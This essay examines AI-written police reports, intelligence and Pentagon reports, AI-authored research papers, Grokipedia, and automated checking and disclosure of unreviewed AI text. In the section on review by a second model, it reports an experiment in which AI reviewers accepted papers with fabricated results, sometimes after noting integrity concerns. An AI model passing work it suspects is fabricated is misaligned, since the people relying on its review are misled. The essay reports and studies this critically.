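Adams and colleagues tested the claim in Manchester in 2024. They randomly assigned 42 officers to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual, then measured the minutes between opening and submitting each of 755 reports.

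| Reports included | Number | Average without AI | Difference with AI (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 755 | 111 min | −30 min (40) |
| All but the longest 5% | 717 | 47 min | +3 min (3.5) |
| Under four hours | 732 | 51 min | +2 min (4.2) |
| Under one hour | 496 | 30 min | +0.4 min (1.7) |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The first row is not very informative because a few reports stayed open for so long that the standard deviation was more than 500 minutes, when Adams and colleagues had planned for 47. The second row is more informative, and makes an average saving of more than about four minutes unlikely. Dropping reports because they took a long time could hide a benefit for those reports, but a further analysis of 6,084 reports over a year also found no significant effect.

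The measured time includes entering data about every person and piece of property, which Draft One doesn't do. The narrative may therefore have been too small a part of the job to affect the total much, or officers may have spent the time they saved on checking the drafts. It would be encouraging if they had, but the trial didn't record what officers changed. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after three months, and their deputy chief told reporters that reviewing the drafts had reduced the time saved, according to EFF.

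*Writing at the speed of hype* (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a survey after the Manchester trial, 48 per cent of the officers who had used Draft One said it saved them time. Supervisors also thought the reports had improved.

A blind test didn't confirm the supervisors' impression. For *A Good College Essay but a Bad Police Report* (May 2026), Adams and five colleagues gave 80 reports from a randomised trial, 20 of them written with Draft One, to 92 police supervisors. The supervisors averaged almost 22 years of approving reports and didn't know which ones involved AI. They saw no difference in overall quality but rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy. The gap would move a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th, according to the ACLU. The supervisors did no better than chance at picking out the AI-assisted reports.

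The accuracy finding is weaker than it sounds because it concerns how accurate the reports seemed, and its p-value of 0.038 is unimpressive for a study that tested six aspects of quality. All six estimates were unfavorable to AI, but the same people made all six ratings, so they aren't independent evidence. Still, the study doesn't support the claim that AI improves police reports. Axon's own 2024 study, with 24 experts, found Draft One equal or better on five measures, but the list in Police Magazine shows that accuracy wasn't among them.

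Supervisors were selective, approving only about 22 per cent of the reports. But they approved AI-assisted reports as often as the others, even though they rated them less accurate and less complete. A sergeant's signature therefore adds little protection against the particular faults of AI drafts.

### State laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025. The law requires police to put a notice on every page of a report they write with AI, according to KVPR (2025). They must also name the program, and the officer must sign to verify the report's accuracy, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. *SB 524*, a law firm's guide, explains that departments must keep the first AI draft for as long as the official report, with a record of who used the AI and which recordings went into it. The AI draft counts as the officer's statement only if it is the signed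 official report.

A version of the bill published by the California Legislature (2025) would also have required the software to keep every change and identify who made it. With only the first draft and the final report, a lawyer can see that a sentence changed, but not whether the officer or a sergeant changed it.

According to EFF, Utah's SB 180, also passed in 2025, requires a disclaimer on police reports that contain AI-generated text, and officers must certify that they checked the reports for accuracy. A trade article reprinted by Caribbean Focus dates California's law to 1 January 2026 and calls it the first of its kind, but EFF says Utah's came first.

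In July 2026 The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* still named only these two states. About 165 agencies use tools from Code Four, a company founded in April 2025. Three Wyoming police departments are testing AI for reports or evidence, though the state has no law on disclosure or drafts, according to SmarterArticles. There is no reliable national count of departments that use such tools. New York's attorney general's office recently warned state lawmakers, who start a new session in January, about inaccurate AI police reports, according to WKBW's *NY lawmakers consider new rules for police use of artificial intelligence*.

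Local prosecutors can act without a new law. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuse any police narrative written with AI. The prosecutor in Wayne County, Michigan, has only urged restraint. Police leaders elsewhere in Michigan disagree about the tools. Southfield's chief wants officers to rely on their own recollection, while Warren's commissioner accepts that AI may do most of the writing because officers still have to attest to the result. Axon similarly argues on a help page that officers already sign reports they didn't write themselves, such as those they dictate by phone. But an officer who dictates a report has chosen the facts and most of the words.

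The ACLU and EFF want police to stop using AI to write reports. They are right that nobody has shown a benefit large enough to justify the risk to officers' memory. But nobody has counted the factual errors in reports that officers write themselves, and the supervisors in the blind test sent most of those reports back too.

### Two rulings in Arizona

In November 2026 Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner in Maricopa County, had to decide whether there was enough evidence to hold a man a state trooper had arrested for drunk driving. The trooper's statement described a car doing over 100 mph, a smell of alcohol and open containers. It ended with a notice that Truleo's AI had helped generate the report and that all the facts came from the officer's account. Fenzel released the man, according to ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report*. He wrote that he couldn't weigh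 the allegations without knowing how much of the narrative AI had written, and that the officer's original account wasn't attached. Prosecutors could still pursue the case, and the man was later charged.

In the Gilbert case, Fenzel rejected a felony charge mainly because the narrative mentioned no specific threats. He accepted the lesser charges but gave the evidence limited weight because he didn't know what AI had contributed, even though the officer had signed Draft One's full declaration. Gilbert police say they know of no other commissioner in the county who has raised this concern, so it may be his alone.

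Two days before the Gilbert arrest, the county's prosecutors sent police a longer model disclosure. It has the officer state that AI served only as a writing aid, for tasks such as grammar and organisation, and that the officer provided all the facts. This could be true of someone who typed up notes and had AI tidy them, but an officer who used Draft One in the ordinary way could hardly sign it truthfully, because the software took most of the facts from the recording. That officer would do better to attach the first draft and any notes made before reading it, so that a judge could see what the officer had added or corrected.

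## How far has report production without human review gone?

An officer must still sign a police report drafted by AI, however quickly they read it. In 2026, CIA and Pentagon officials described AI-written reports but didn't say whether anyone had to check them before they went out. Companies and researchers have also released papers, and in one case an encyclopedia, written entirely by AI.

Usually only the drafting of such texts happens without humans, though news stories often say that no humans were involved at all. To see where people took part, it helps to ask who chose the question, who read the text before release, who could have stopped it and who used it.

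### The CIA's first AI-generated report

On 9 April 2026, Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in a speech in Washington that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reported this in similar terms. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, summarising a Politico story, called the report "fully autonomous". Eight days after the speech, Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) said that no humans had been involved. The wording got stronger, but none of these accounts adds facts about how the agency made the report.

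The CIA has not said publicly what the report was about, who received it or whether an officer read it first. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), a commentator's account of the speech, calls it a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that runs spies. The other accounts don't mention this. If that account is right, the report may have been less ambitious than the headlines suggest, because the directorate mostly passes on what its sources have said, while the agency's analysts assess its meaning. Putting an officer's notes into a standard format is closer to drafting a police narrative than to predicting a foreign government's next move. The draft can still introduce a serious error, for instance by dropping the words "he had heard that" and presenting a source's hearsay as something he saw.

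Ellis also said the agency plans to give analysts AI "co-workers" within about two years. These will draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards. Within ten years, he said, officers will manage teams of AI agents. He promised that people would keep making the important decisions and that the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". That is hard to reconcile with having it draft key judgments, the few sentences at the top of an assessment that a busy reader is most likely to see. Analysts can rewrite them, but people who edit a draft tend to keep much of what is in it.

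The agency's director made a similar promise in June. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, Ratcliffe (2026) said that "only people can decide which path to follow", but he also said the CIA would take "smart risks" with AI instead of waiting for a risk-free approach. Neither official promised that a person would read every report. If a president decided to send troops, a human would still be making the key decision, even if nobody had checked the report he relied on.

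### Reports to Congress

The Pentagon's best-known figure comes from Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, who said at a think-tank event in June 2026 that AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. In the transcript, published in Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026), this looks more like an illustration than a measurement. Michael was listing things employees can do with GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and he didn't name a report or say whether the five hours included checking it.

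The interviewer then asked about hallucinations. Michael replied that the department had written policies and that 50,000 people had taken an hour's training, which is about one in 30 of the platform's 1.5 million users. He compared the risks to those of a web browser and didn't mention anyone reviewing what the AI wrote.

In an earlier and more concrete example, Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, recalled in April that he had told a short-staffed team that owed Congress a report to use GenAI.mil and "do the best you can". According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), the team came back about a week later and called the result its best report in five years. Somebody had evidently read the report, since the team rated it, but it is less clear whether anyone checked it. The team used AI because it was short of people, and a thorough check would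 have needed people too. The only published opinion of the report is the team's own, passed on by Glassman, who didn't identify the report.

Ars Technica's *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* describes the Pentagon's process for reviewing these reports as unclear. The Pentagon also didn't respond to Rogelberg's request for comment for *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (2026). It may have a good process that it hasn't described. But Congress uses the reports to oversee military spending, so a false figure could mislead the people who are supposed to catch the department's mistakes.

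Congress also chose the questions by writing the reporting requirements into law. According to Ars Technica, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, counted just over 500 required reports in 2000 and more than 1,400 in 2020. The Pentagon could take three to six months just to identify the requirements and assign each report to a team, and faster drafting would not shorten that stage.

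### Papers written from start to finish by AI

In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI tested whether its AI Scientist-v2 could get a paper through peer review. The system proposes ideas, runs machine-learning experiments and writes up the results. Sakana submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One received an average score of 6.33 out of 10, high enough for acceptance. Sakana withdrew it, as it had agreed with the organisers in advance.

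The system wrote the whole text, but people chose the workshop and picked the three papers from a larger number. The peer reviewers were also people and knew that some submissions might come from AI. Workshops are also easier to get into than the main conference. Sakana's staff checked the accepted paper and found that it credited a well-known type of neural network to the wrong source.

The results look worse without that selection. Also in 2025, Joeran Beel, Min-Yen Kan and Moritz Baumgart tested an earlier version of the system. Coding errors caused 42 per cent of its experiments to fail, and the manuscripts contained some invented numbers and placeholders such as "Conclusions Here". Each paper cost between $6 and $15.

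By 2026 AI could do far harder research, but people still took part. OpenAI solved ten open mathematics problems with its Astra model for about $2,000 in computation. People then prepared the manuscripts with the same model, as the company explains in the announcement quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. In September its agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluids, in about 88 hours. OpenAI's staff had launched them after hearing rumours that others had solved two such problems, according to the company's account, reproduced on Willison's blog.

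Johannes Schmitt, a Swiss mathematician, announced that GPT-5 had solved an open problem without human input, then published a paper that labels every paragraph as written by a person or an AI. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* points out that the labels don't show who wrote the prompt or who selected the output. Schmitt's paper used several AI models for proofs, prose and code, and somebody had to combine the results.

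AI-generated papers can also enter the literature without review. In 2025 Martin Monperrus, Benoit Baudry and Clément Vidal invented a scholar called Rachel So and published more than ten such papers under her name. Other papers cited So's work, and a journal invited her to review a submission.

One of these papers, So (2025), in *Writing Approaches Blending Human and Machine Capabilities*, covers research on writing with AI. It reports that in Wan and colleagues' CoCo Matrix, the "most effective partnerships" often have the writer planning and the AI producing the text. But Wan and colleagues found only that this arrangement was the most common, and did not rank any by effectiveness. Because the reference is real and the claim sounds sensible, someone designing a writing course could easily act on it.

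### An encyclopedia too large to read

Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia, is the clearest example of publication without prior human review. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. xAI's language model, Grok, writes and fact-checks the articles and assesses the corrections that readers suggest. One person would have needed more than 70 working years to read every article once, at ten minutes each.

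Soon after Grokipedia launched, Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis compared it with Wikipedia. They found that Grokipedia cited Stormfront, a neo-Nazi website, 42 times. The cited pages exist and may support the sentences attached to them, but an editor would not have trusted the source. In January 2026 *The Guardian* found that ChatGPT was citing Grokipedia in some of its answers, so Grokipedia's unchecked errors can end up in other people's reports.

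Smaller mistakes also survive in this kind of work. In LLMpedia, an encyclopedia that researchers generate with language models, an entry on a quantum physics problem refers to axioms in the style of "Abram Kolmogorov". Kolmogorov's first name was Andrey, and his axioms concern probability. A student might copy the wrong name into an essay, though a physicist would notice it at once.

| Text | Who chose the question? | Who read it before release? | Who could stop it? | Who used it? |
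|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA report | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Glassman's report | Congress, by law | The team, though how closely is unknown | The team and its superiors | Congress |
| AI Scientist-v2 paper | The system, within a theme set by the workshop | Sakana's staff and the peer reviewers | Sakana and the organisers | Nobody as research; it was a test |
| Grokipedia | xAI and its software | As a rule, nobody | xAI | The public and some chatbots |

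Even Grokipedia has people who decided to build it and can take it offline. People also wrote the prompts for the 2025 journalism report and chose to publish it. But the power to stop a text is of little use to someone who doesn't know what it says. Grokipedia's owner could delete any article but will seldom do so before a reader complains.

### Automated citation checking

Software could check at least part of a report that nobody will read before release. The simplest check looks up each reference in library databases and flags any with no match, or with the wrong author or date. This would have caught the book that Deloitte attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, but it would have passed Rachel So's reference to the CoCo Matrix and the references to Stormfront.

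More advanced software splits the text into separate claims, fetches the source cited for each one and uses a language model to check whether the source supports the claim. In 2025 Kevin Wu and colleagues published SourceCheckup, which does this for medical answers. Its verdicts matched the consensus of a group of doctors 88 per cent of the time.

That is impressive, but it isn't enough to replace a reviewer. Suppose software is right about 88 per cent of claims, true and false alike, and checks the earlier invented report with 200 claims, six of them false. It will flag about five of the false claims (6 × 0.88) and about 23 of the true ones (194 × 0.12). A person can check these 28 claims in a couple of hours and find the five false ones. Without a person, the program would have to publish or delete all 28, and deleting them would remove more than four true claims for every false one.

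Some checks can be almost perfect because they don't need a language model's judgement. A program can search a court order for the exact words of a quotation, and would have flagged the one that Deloitte attributed to a judge. It can also recalculate every percentage in a table. Any organisation that publishes AI text should probably run such checks, however else the text is reviewed.

### Review by a second model

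A second AI model can check the whole draft for weak arguments and bad references. *Counting the Bandages* and tests by Fox and colleagues showed that this can work very well when the defect is specific and the model can look up the right source, but that it is much less reliable at finding omissions.

An AI reviewer may also find a fault and approve the text anyway. In *BadScientist*, a 2025 experiment, Fengqing Jiang and colleagues had one AI system write papers with fabricated results and other models review them. The reviewers accepted up to 82 per cent of the papers, sometimes after raising concerns about their integrity. A journal editor would treat suspected fabrication as a reason not to proceed, but these reviewers treated it as one weakness among several. Newer models may do better.

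The deeper difficulty is that different models often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. Models learn from much of the same text, so they can pick up the same misconceptions.

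Shared errors greatly reduce the value of a second check. A reviewer that catches 90 per cent of the six false claims leaves 0.6 on average. If three of the six come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares, it catches none of those and leaves 3.3 on average (3 + 3 × 0.1). Running the same reviewer again only reduces this to 3.03. Because the two passes agree, the report may look safer than it is.

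Human reviewers share misconceptions too. The remedy in both cases is to give the second reviewer something different to work with. In the invented damp report, a second model that reads the draft and the same list of inspection records may also count records instead of flats and approve the wrong figure. A program that counts the different addresses on the list will get the right one. An organisation gains more from a check that uses another method than from a third and fourth model reading the same page. (Whether a law accepts any of this as review is a separate matter.)

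### What a proof checker can do

Mathematicians have a much better automated reviewer, the proof checker. Programs such as Lean test whether each step of an argument follows, by fixed rules, from definitions, axioms and earlier steps, so a false step fails even if it reads smoothly. Someone first has to translate the problem and its proof into Lean's language, which AI can now do. If a step is missing, the writer can put in the word "sorry" and carry on, as *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) explains, so gaps are clearly marked.

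The same AI can therefore write both a proof and its translation without the problem of shared errors, because Lean doesn't rely on the AI's opinion of its own work. Anyone can rerun the check, so nobody had to take OpenAI's word for the mathematics when it released its Navier–Stokes proof, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out. Lean can also check arguments that no person could read. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, producing some 14 million lines of code, which would take more than five months to read at one line a second without sleep.

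Most claims in reports don't follow from axioms. Lean could confirm that 180 is 15 per cent of 1,200, but not that the inspector went to the right flat or that a stain on the wall was damp. It is even less useful for deciding whether the city should buy extractor fans, which depends on what else the money could pay for.

Even in mathematics, people have to check that the code matches the written proof. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code for Navier–Stokes did not match OpenAI's paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The result stands, but a mathematician who studied the paper was not studying the argument that Lean had checked. An organisation could make a similar mistake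 by checking one draft of a report and publishing another.

### What the Yang–Mills committee found

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved that the equations of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe fundamental forces, have a sound mathematical basis. The proof settles half of a problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million.

OpenAI had asked five outside experts to examine the work. According to *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a hostile blog post by Peter Woit of Columbia University, the physicist David Gross led the group, which also included Jaffe, Douglas, Klebanov and Nekrasov. On 10 November the group declared itself satisfied. Its members had checked that the theorem in the roughly million-line Lean code matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports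 that they had also received a 1,147-page proof in ordinary mathematical language, which they said they "do not claim to fully understand".

It was reasonable for them to accept a proof they didn't fully understand, because Lean had checked its steps. They could spend their time on things Lean can't check. In their November assessment, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, they also found that the work did not properly credit the earlier human research it rests on. Mint traces the proof's techniques to Tadeusz Balaban's work in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told the magazine that ten Balabans could have finished the job by the 1990s.

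No proof checker would have detected this. Lean records which results a theorem depends on, but not who thought of them. Automated checks on ordinary reports can have the same gap. An AI could reword a university's analysis of damp and present it as the housing department's own. Every figure would be correct and every automated check would pass, but readers would not know who could best explain the method, and the university would lose the credit for its work.

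There are at least two cases besides Yang–Mills. Quanta Magazine reports that AI-assisted work on Navier–Stokes relied heavily on a strategy devised by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Scientific American describes another case, in which a mathematician praised OpenAI's mathematicians for trying to attribute ideas correctly in their paper, but said that the press release left out important recent research. So someone who knows the field may have to read the announcement as well as the paper.

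Woit also objects to OpenAI describing some further material in the announcement as a "unified completion of the Standard Model". The Standard Model is the accepted theory of fundamental particles, and in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* he says the construction leaves out the Higgs field, an essential part of that theory. A proof checker couldn't settle this either, because the dispute is about what to call the result, not whether the proof works.

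A correct proof can also be of little immediate use. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the 166-page Navier–Stokes manuscript but had so far learned very little from it. Henry Yuen had a similar reaction to an AI proof that began where one of his own papers left off. He writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon but would still not know why anyone would have tried that approach. People commission most reports because they want to understand something, so teaching readers little would be a more serious fault in a report than in a proof.

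### Is it worth skipping the review?

The main arguments for unreviewed reports are that they are fast and cheap, and that AI can write reports that nobody would otherwise write. The first two are weaker than they seem, because a fully checked AI draft could still save most of the time. If Michael's figures are right and a report to Congress contains 200 claims, a full check would take about 13 hours at the earlier guess of four minutes per claim. Drafting and checking together would take 18 hours instead of 200, so the Pentagon could check every claim and still save 91 per cent of the time. A difficult report might need three times as much checking, but the saving would still be over 75 per cent.

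Skipping the check may not save that time overall, because it can pass the work on to readers. If 20 congressional aides each check the report themselves, they will spend 260 hours on a job that one reviewer could have done in 13, though each aide is more likely to assume that somebody else has already checked it.

Speed is a better argument for skipping human review when information goes out of date quickly. An AI might write a warning about missile movements within a minute, and an hour's review could make it useless. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, argues more generally that the intelligence agencies risk becoming obsolete unless they change how they work. For an urgent warning, it may be right to send the text at once, tell the recipient that nobody has checked it, and have an analyst review it immediately afterwards. Few reports are that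 urgent, and an annual report to Congress is not one of them.

The strongest argument for skipping human review is that AI can write reports that would not otherwise exist. The housing department might give every tenant a one-page account of the damp in their own flat. Nobody would write 1,200 of these by hand, and even reading them at ten minutes each would take 200 hours. Tenants know their flats, so many would spot a mistake, and an error about the bathroom ceiling would do little harm if they could easily get it corrected.

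The department could also check 60 randomly chosen pages in ten hours. If it found no errors, it could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one page in 20 was wrong. That would be good enough if the pages were only used to inform tenants, and better than telling them nothing. But nearly 60 households could still have a page with an error in it, which would be too many if the department also used the pages to decide which families to rehouse.

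## What does a human preface do?

A housing department that sends tenants pages nobody has read can at least tell them so, and in a long report the natural place to do that is a preface. The one-page preface to the 2025 journalism report shows what a publisher can tell readers about an unreviewed text and how much of that they have to take on trust.

### What a reader can check in the 2025 preface

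Caswell says the preface is the only part of the report a human wrote. He describes the 12 prompts and notes that there were "no rehearsals" and that the report "contains some hallucinations and errors". He also says the roles have reversed since 2024, because AI did the whole project this time and people only summarised it on a page.

The method is the easiest thing for readers to check, because they can compare the published prompts with the steps described in the 2024 report. Running the prompts again could show that an agent can write such a report, but not that no human worked on this one.

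Authorship is harder to check, because readers can't tell a sentence GPT-5 wrote from one that somebody quietly improved. The claim that there were no rehearsals is also hard to check, since the prompts don't show how many times anyone submitted them. A complete log of the account or an outside observer on the day of the run would settle most of this. Without either, readers depend on Caswell's word. He had some reason to want a clean first run, but someone trying to make the agent look good would presumably have removed the hallucinations.

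The preface isn't quite consistent about what people did. Caswell first says that a human wrote each prompt, with significant help from GPT-5 Pro. He later writes that "the only human involvement was to submit the prompts in sequence" and to format the report. Writing 12 prompts and putting them in order is much more than submitting them. He may have meant only the work on the report's text, but a reader who remembers the later sentence will think people did less than they did.

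Readers can confirm the preface's warning about errors by finding one, but Caswell doesn't say how many there are, what kind they are or which chapters contain them. The importance of the experiment is a matter of opinion. In the post that introduces the preface, he tells readers that AI is "probably much, much more capable than you realise". He never says that the second report is as good as the first, and readers can judge his claim only by reading both and deciding whether it is.

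### Five things a publisher can do in a preface

In a preface, a publisher can state who or what wrote the text, describe the method, warn of errors, endorse the content as sound, and accept responsibility for it. Caswell does the first three. He doesn't vouch for any of the agent's scenarios or name anyone who will answer for false claims or correct them. He praises the experiment, which readers could easily mistake for praise of the report, especially because people had formatted the report to look like its predecessor.

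The preface was right not to endorse the content, since nobody had examined it. But a publisher can still take responsibility for a text that none of its staff has read by promising to correct mistakes, and its readers need that promise more than most.

A preface does not change the text that follows it. The invented damp report puts the share of damp flats at 20 per cent, but the records show 15 per cent. If the director adds a preface that warns of errors, the figure is still wrong, and a journalist who finds the chapter through a search engine may never see the warning.

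Caswell and Fang's 2024 disclosure note on GPT-4's summary is 28 words long. It doesn't warn of errors, but it is useful because it identifies the draft report as GPT-4's source, and the finished report is in the same file. Readers who compare the summary with the finished report can find the 20 missing guests. It is unclear from the phrase "lightly edited" whether Caswell and Fang made this comparison themselves.

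They took responsibility for the report in its introduction, calling it their own interpretation of what the participants said, "necessarily incomplete and unavoidably subjective to some degree". Nobody could honestly have written this about the 2025 report, because no person had interpreted anything.

A longer statement can still omit any mention of checking. *Human or AI Authorship Declaration Standard*, which sorts texts into four levels from "AI Free" to "AI Written", offers the declaration from P. Duignan's 2026 book *Surfing AI* as a model. Duignan lists five AI tools and estimates that fewer than 5 per cent of the sentences changed. Four of the tools also helped find information for the book, but the declaration doesn't mention whether anyone verified it.

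### A battery book with a 33-page preface

In April 2019 the scientific publisher Springer Nature published *Lithium-Ion Batteries*, a summary of more than 150 research articles. The named author, Beta Writer, is a computer program. The sentence "This book was machine-generated" appears where readers would expect information about the author, according to Axios' *An AI-written science book* (2019). People wrote only the preface, which is 33 pages long according to Towards Data Science's *A machine-generated book and an algorithmic author*. The program's text takes up fewer than 250 pages.

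Much of the preface describes the method. Physics Today's *Here come the robot authors* (2019) reports that Christian Chiarcos and Niko Schenk, the computational linguists behind Beta Writer, explain there how the program turned 1,086 papers into a book. It grouped similar papers into chapters and sections, then selected and reworded important sentences, with a reference after each one. This makes the book easier to check than the 2025 report, where much of the raw material came from people who don't exist.

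In the preface, as quoted by TechCrunch, Henning Schoenenberger of Springer Nature writes that the publisher "clearly decided not to manually polish or copy-edit any of the texts", so that readers could see the technology's limits. When The Scholarly Kitchen asked him about peer review in an interview, *The Robots Are Writing* (2019), he replied that the program had used only peer-reviewed papers, that readers could click through to every source, and that editors and chemists had supervised the process and given regular feedback.

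*A new type of writer* (Schwenkenbecher, 2020) describes how battery experts at the publisher rated several interim versions for content and style, and the linguists then adjusted their methods. This feedback was mostly about the program. It is a good way to improve the next version, but it doesn't replace comparing the finished book with the papers. Peer review of the papers can't show whether the program reworded them correctly.

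The book contained some nonsense. Chemistry World found a sentence on page 166 with the words "makes attempting to investigation the properties of polymer electrolytes correctly". The editors Hakim Meskine and Babak Mostaghaci called the preface clear and very informative in *Beta's Draft* (Advanced Science News, 2019). They mainly complained that the book didn't indicate which findings deserved more trust than others.

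The preface also raises the question of who is accountable for machine-generated content "from an ethical point of view", and leaves it open. That was a fair question for the whole field in 2019, but Springer Nature had chosen the topic, supplied the papers and published the book, so it could have stated its own responsibility.

The preface was cautious about the book's content, but Springer Nature has since endorsed it on another page. *Can AI help us manage information overload?* credits the program with "an unbiased summary of all known facts on a subject". Yet every paper came from Springer Nature's own library, and Chiarcos had told Schwenkenbecher that if generous funding produces a glut of papers on one topic, the program passes on the distortion, and that only an expert who reviews the literature by hand can compensate for it. From 2021, however, the publisher offered a format in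 which a human author combines machine-generated overviews with their own text.

People may have had to write the preface in 2019. The Physics Today editorial guesses that Beta Writer could not have given an overview of a whole field or explained why the book existed. By 2025 the agent was writing a critique of its own project, and it could surely have written a page on how the report came about, but that page would have been worth very little. Caswell's account is worth more because he knows whether there were rehearsals and would be embarrassed if someone proved him wrong.

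### How disclosure changes readers' trust

Most experiments on AI disclosure concern news. In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi published two, with 4,976 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling headlines "false". Altay and Gilardi attribute it to people assuming that AI had done all the work without human supervision.

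If that is the reason, a statement that a person reviewed the text should help. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, tested something close to this. They recruited 40 people around a research campus, and each read 12 short articles on politics or lifestyle that ChatGPT had either lightly altered or largely written. The first four carried no disclosure. For the other eight, one group saw a single line at the top, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The other group saw a paragraph that listed what the AI had done, stated that human editors had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

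Participants rated how fair, unbiased and accurate each article was, for a total of up to 15 points. They could also spend a token to see an article's source. After every four articles, they decided whether they would subscribe to the fictional outlet.

| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in lifestyle articles | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Trust in political articles | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
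| Trust in the outlet | 9.9 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |
| Articles whose source they checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |

The single line did almost no harm. The detailed version caused a statistically significant drop in trust in lifestyle articles but left trust in political articles unchanged, though one might expect the reverse. The fall in subscriptions was not quite significant overall, but it was significant for articles that AI had largely written, where the rate was 22 per cent (four people out of 18).

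The groups were small, and everyone read the articles without disclosure first. Participants also believed their tokens were limited, so they may have saved them at the start and spent them later for that reason alone. Eight mentioned spending a token because they were on the last article.

The statement about human review didn't prevent the loss of trust. It appeared in the same paragraph as the list of AI tasks and the address for errors, so we can't tell whether it made the loss smaller or had no effect. Finding out would require comparing two notes that differ only in that sentence. In the interviews, participants criticized the one-line version for not assuring them of human approval, and 22 of the 34 preferred the detailed version. They seem to want the information even though it makes them trust the article less.

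Participants could not tell whether the statement was true. The outlet was invented, and the researchers had not edited the largely AI-written articles, except that they sometimes deleted a paragraph to keep to the length. A real newsroom could make the same claim just as easily.

Work outside journalism is less encouraging. In 2025 Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported 13 experiments in which people consistently placed less trust in professors, analysts, investment funds and others who disclosed using AI. Rewording the disclosure didn't remove the effect. Listing sources may help more than rewording. In an American experiment by Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon, readers trusted articles less when a label attributed them to AI, but listing the articles' sources offset much of the loss. A publisher can honestly list sources even for a report nobody has reviewed, if the sources are real.

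### When honesty costs readers

An honest label should lower readers' trust somewhat, because a report that nobody has checked deserves less confidence than one that two analysts examined closely. But a publisher who omits the label doesn't lose that trust, so readers end up trusting the wrong reports.

Schilke and Reimann found that exposure by a third party hurts trust more than disclosure does. Suppose that an outlet with 100 subscribers would lose 10 by disclosing its use of AI and 30 if somebody else exposed it. If it stays silent, its average loss is 30 subscribers multiplied by the chance of exposure, which is less than 10 whenever that chance is below one in three. If the chance is one in 20, the average loss is 1.5 subscribers. At that chance, exposure would have to lose the outlet more than 200 subscribers for disclosure to be the better choice, and it has only 100.

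The numbers are invented, but the chance of being caught is probably falling, because newer models seldom invent references like the one that exposed Deloitte. Publishers will therefore have less reason to stay honest for the sake of their reputation, which is one argument for compulsory labels.

Publishers who do disclose have a reason to be vague. The one-line note in the experiment reduced trust only slightly, and readers of lightly altered articles learned only that AI had been used to "add an extra layer to the editing process". Few readers could tell from this what the AI had done. Prajod and colleagues suggest that news organisations could favour concise notes, partly because long ones may overload readers. That is sensible advice on length, but a note can also preserve trust by leaving out information that would reduce it.

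Prajod (2026), in *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?*, draws a different lesson from the same 34 readers. She argues that a one-line note makes readers search the article for traces of AI, while they scroll past a detailed one, which leaves both sides with an illusion of transparency. Six of the original 40 participants missed or did not read a disclosure in at least one session, although the researchers had told everyone to read it. Several readers, including eight of the 11 who preferred a single line, proposed a short note that opens into a longer one. For a report, this could mean one plain sentence on the cover and a full page behind it. The sentence has to include the bad news because many people won't turn the page.

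### Who ends up doing the checking?

A warning of errors can seem to leave the checking to readers, who don't have the agent's log and may not check much. In the experiment, participants who saw the detailed disclosure left more than half of the sources unopened. Opening a source showed them only the headline and the original outlet's logo, and more of them mentioned interest in the topic than doubts about the article as their reason for looking.

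Springer Nature and Caswell were both demonstrating a machine's unaided work, so they had good reason not to alter the text. They could still have listed errors on a separate page. In the 2025 report, such a list would have left the agent's text unchanged and saved readers from each having to find the same errors.

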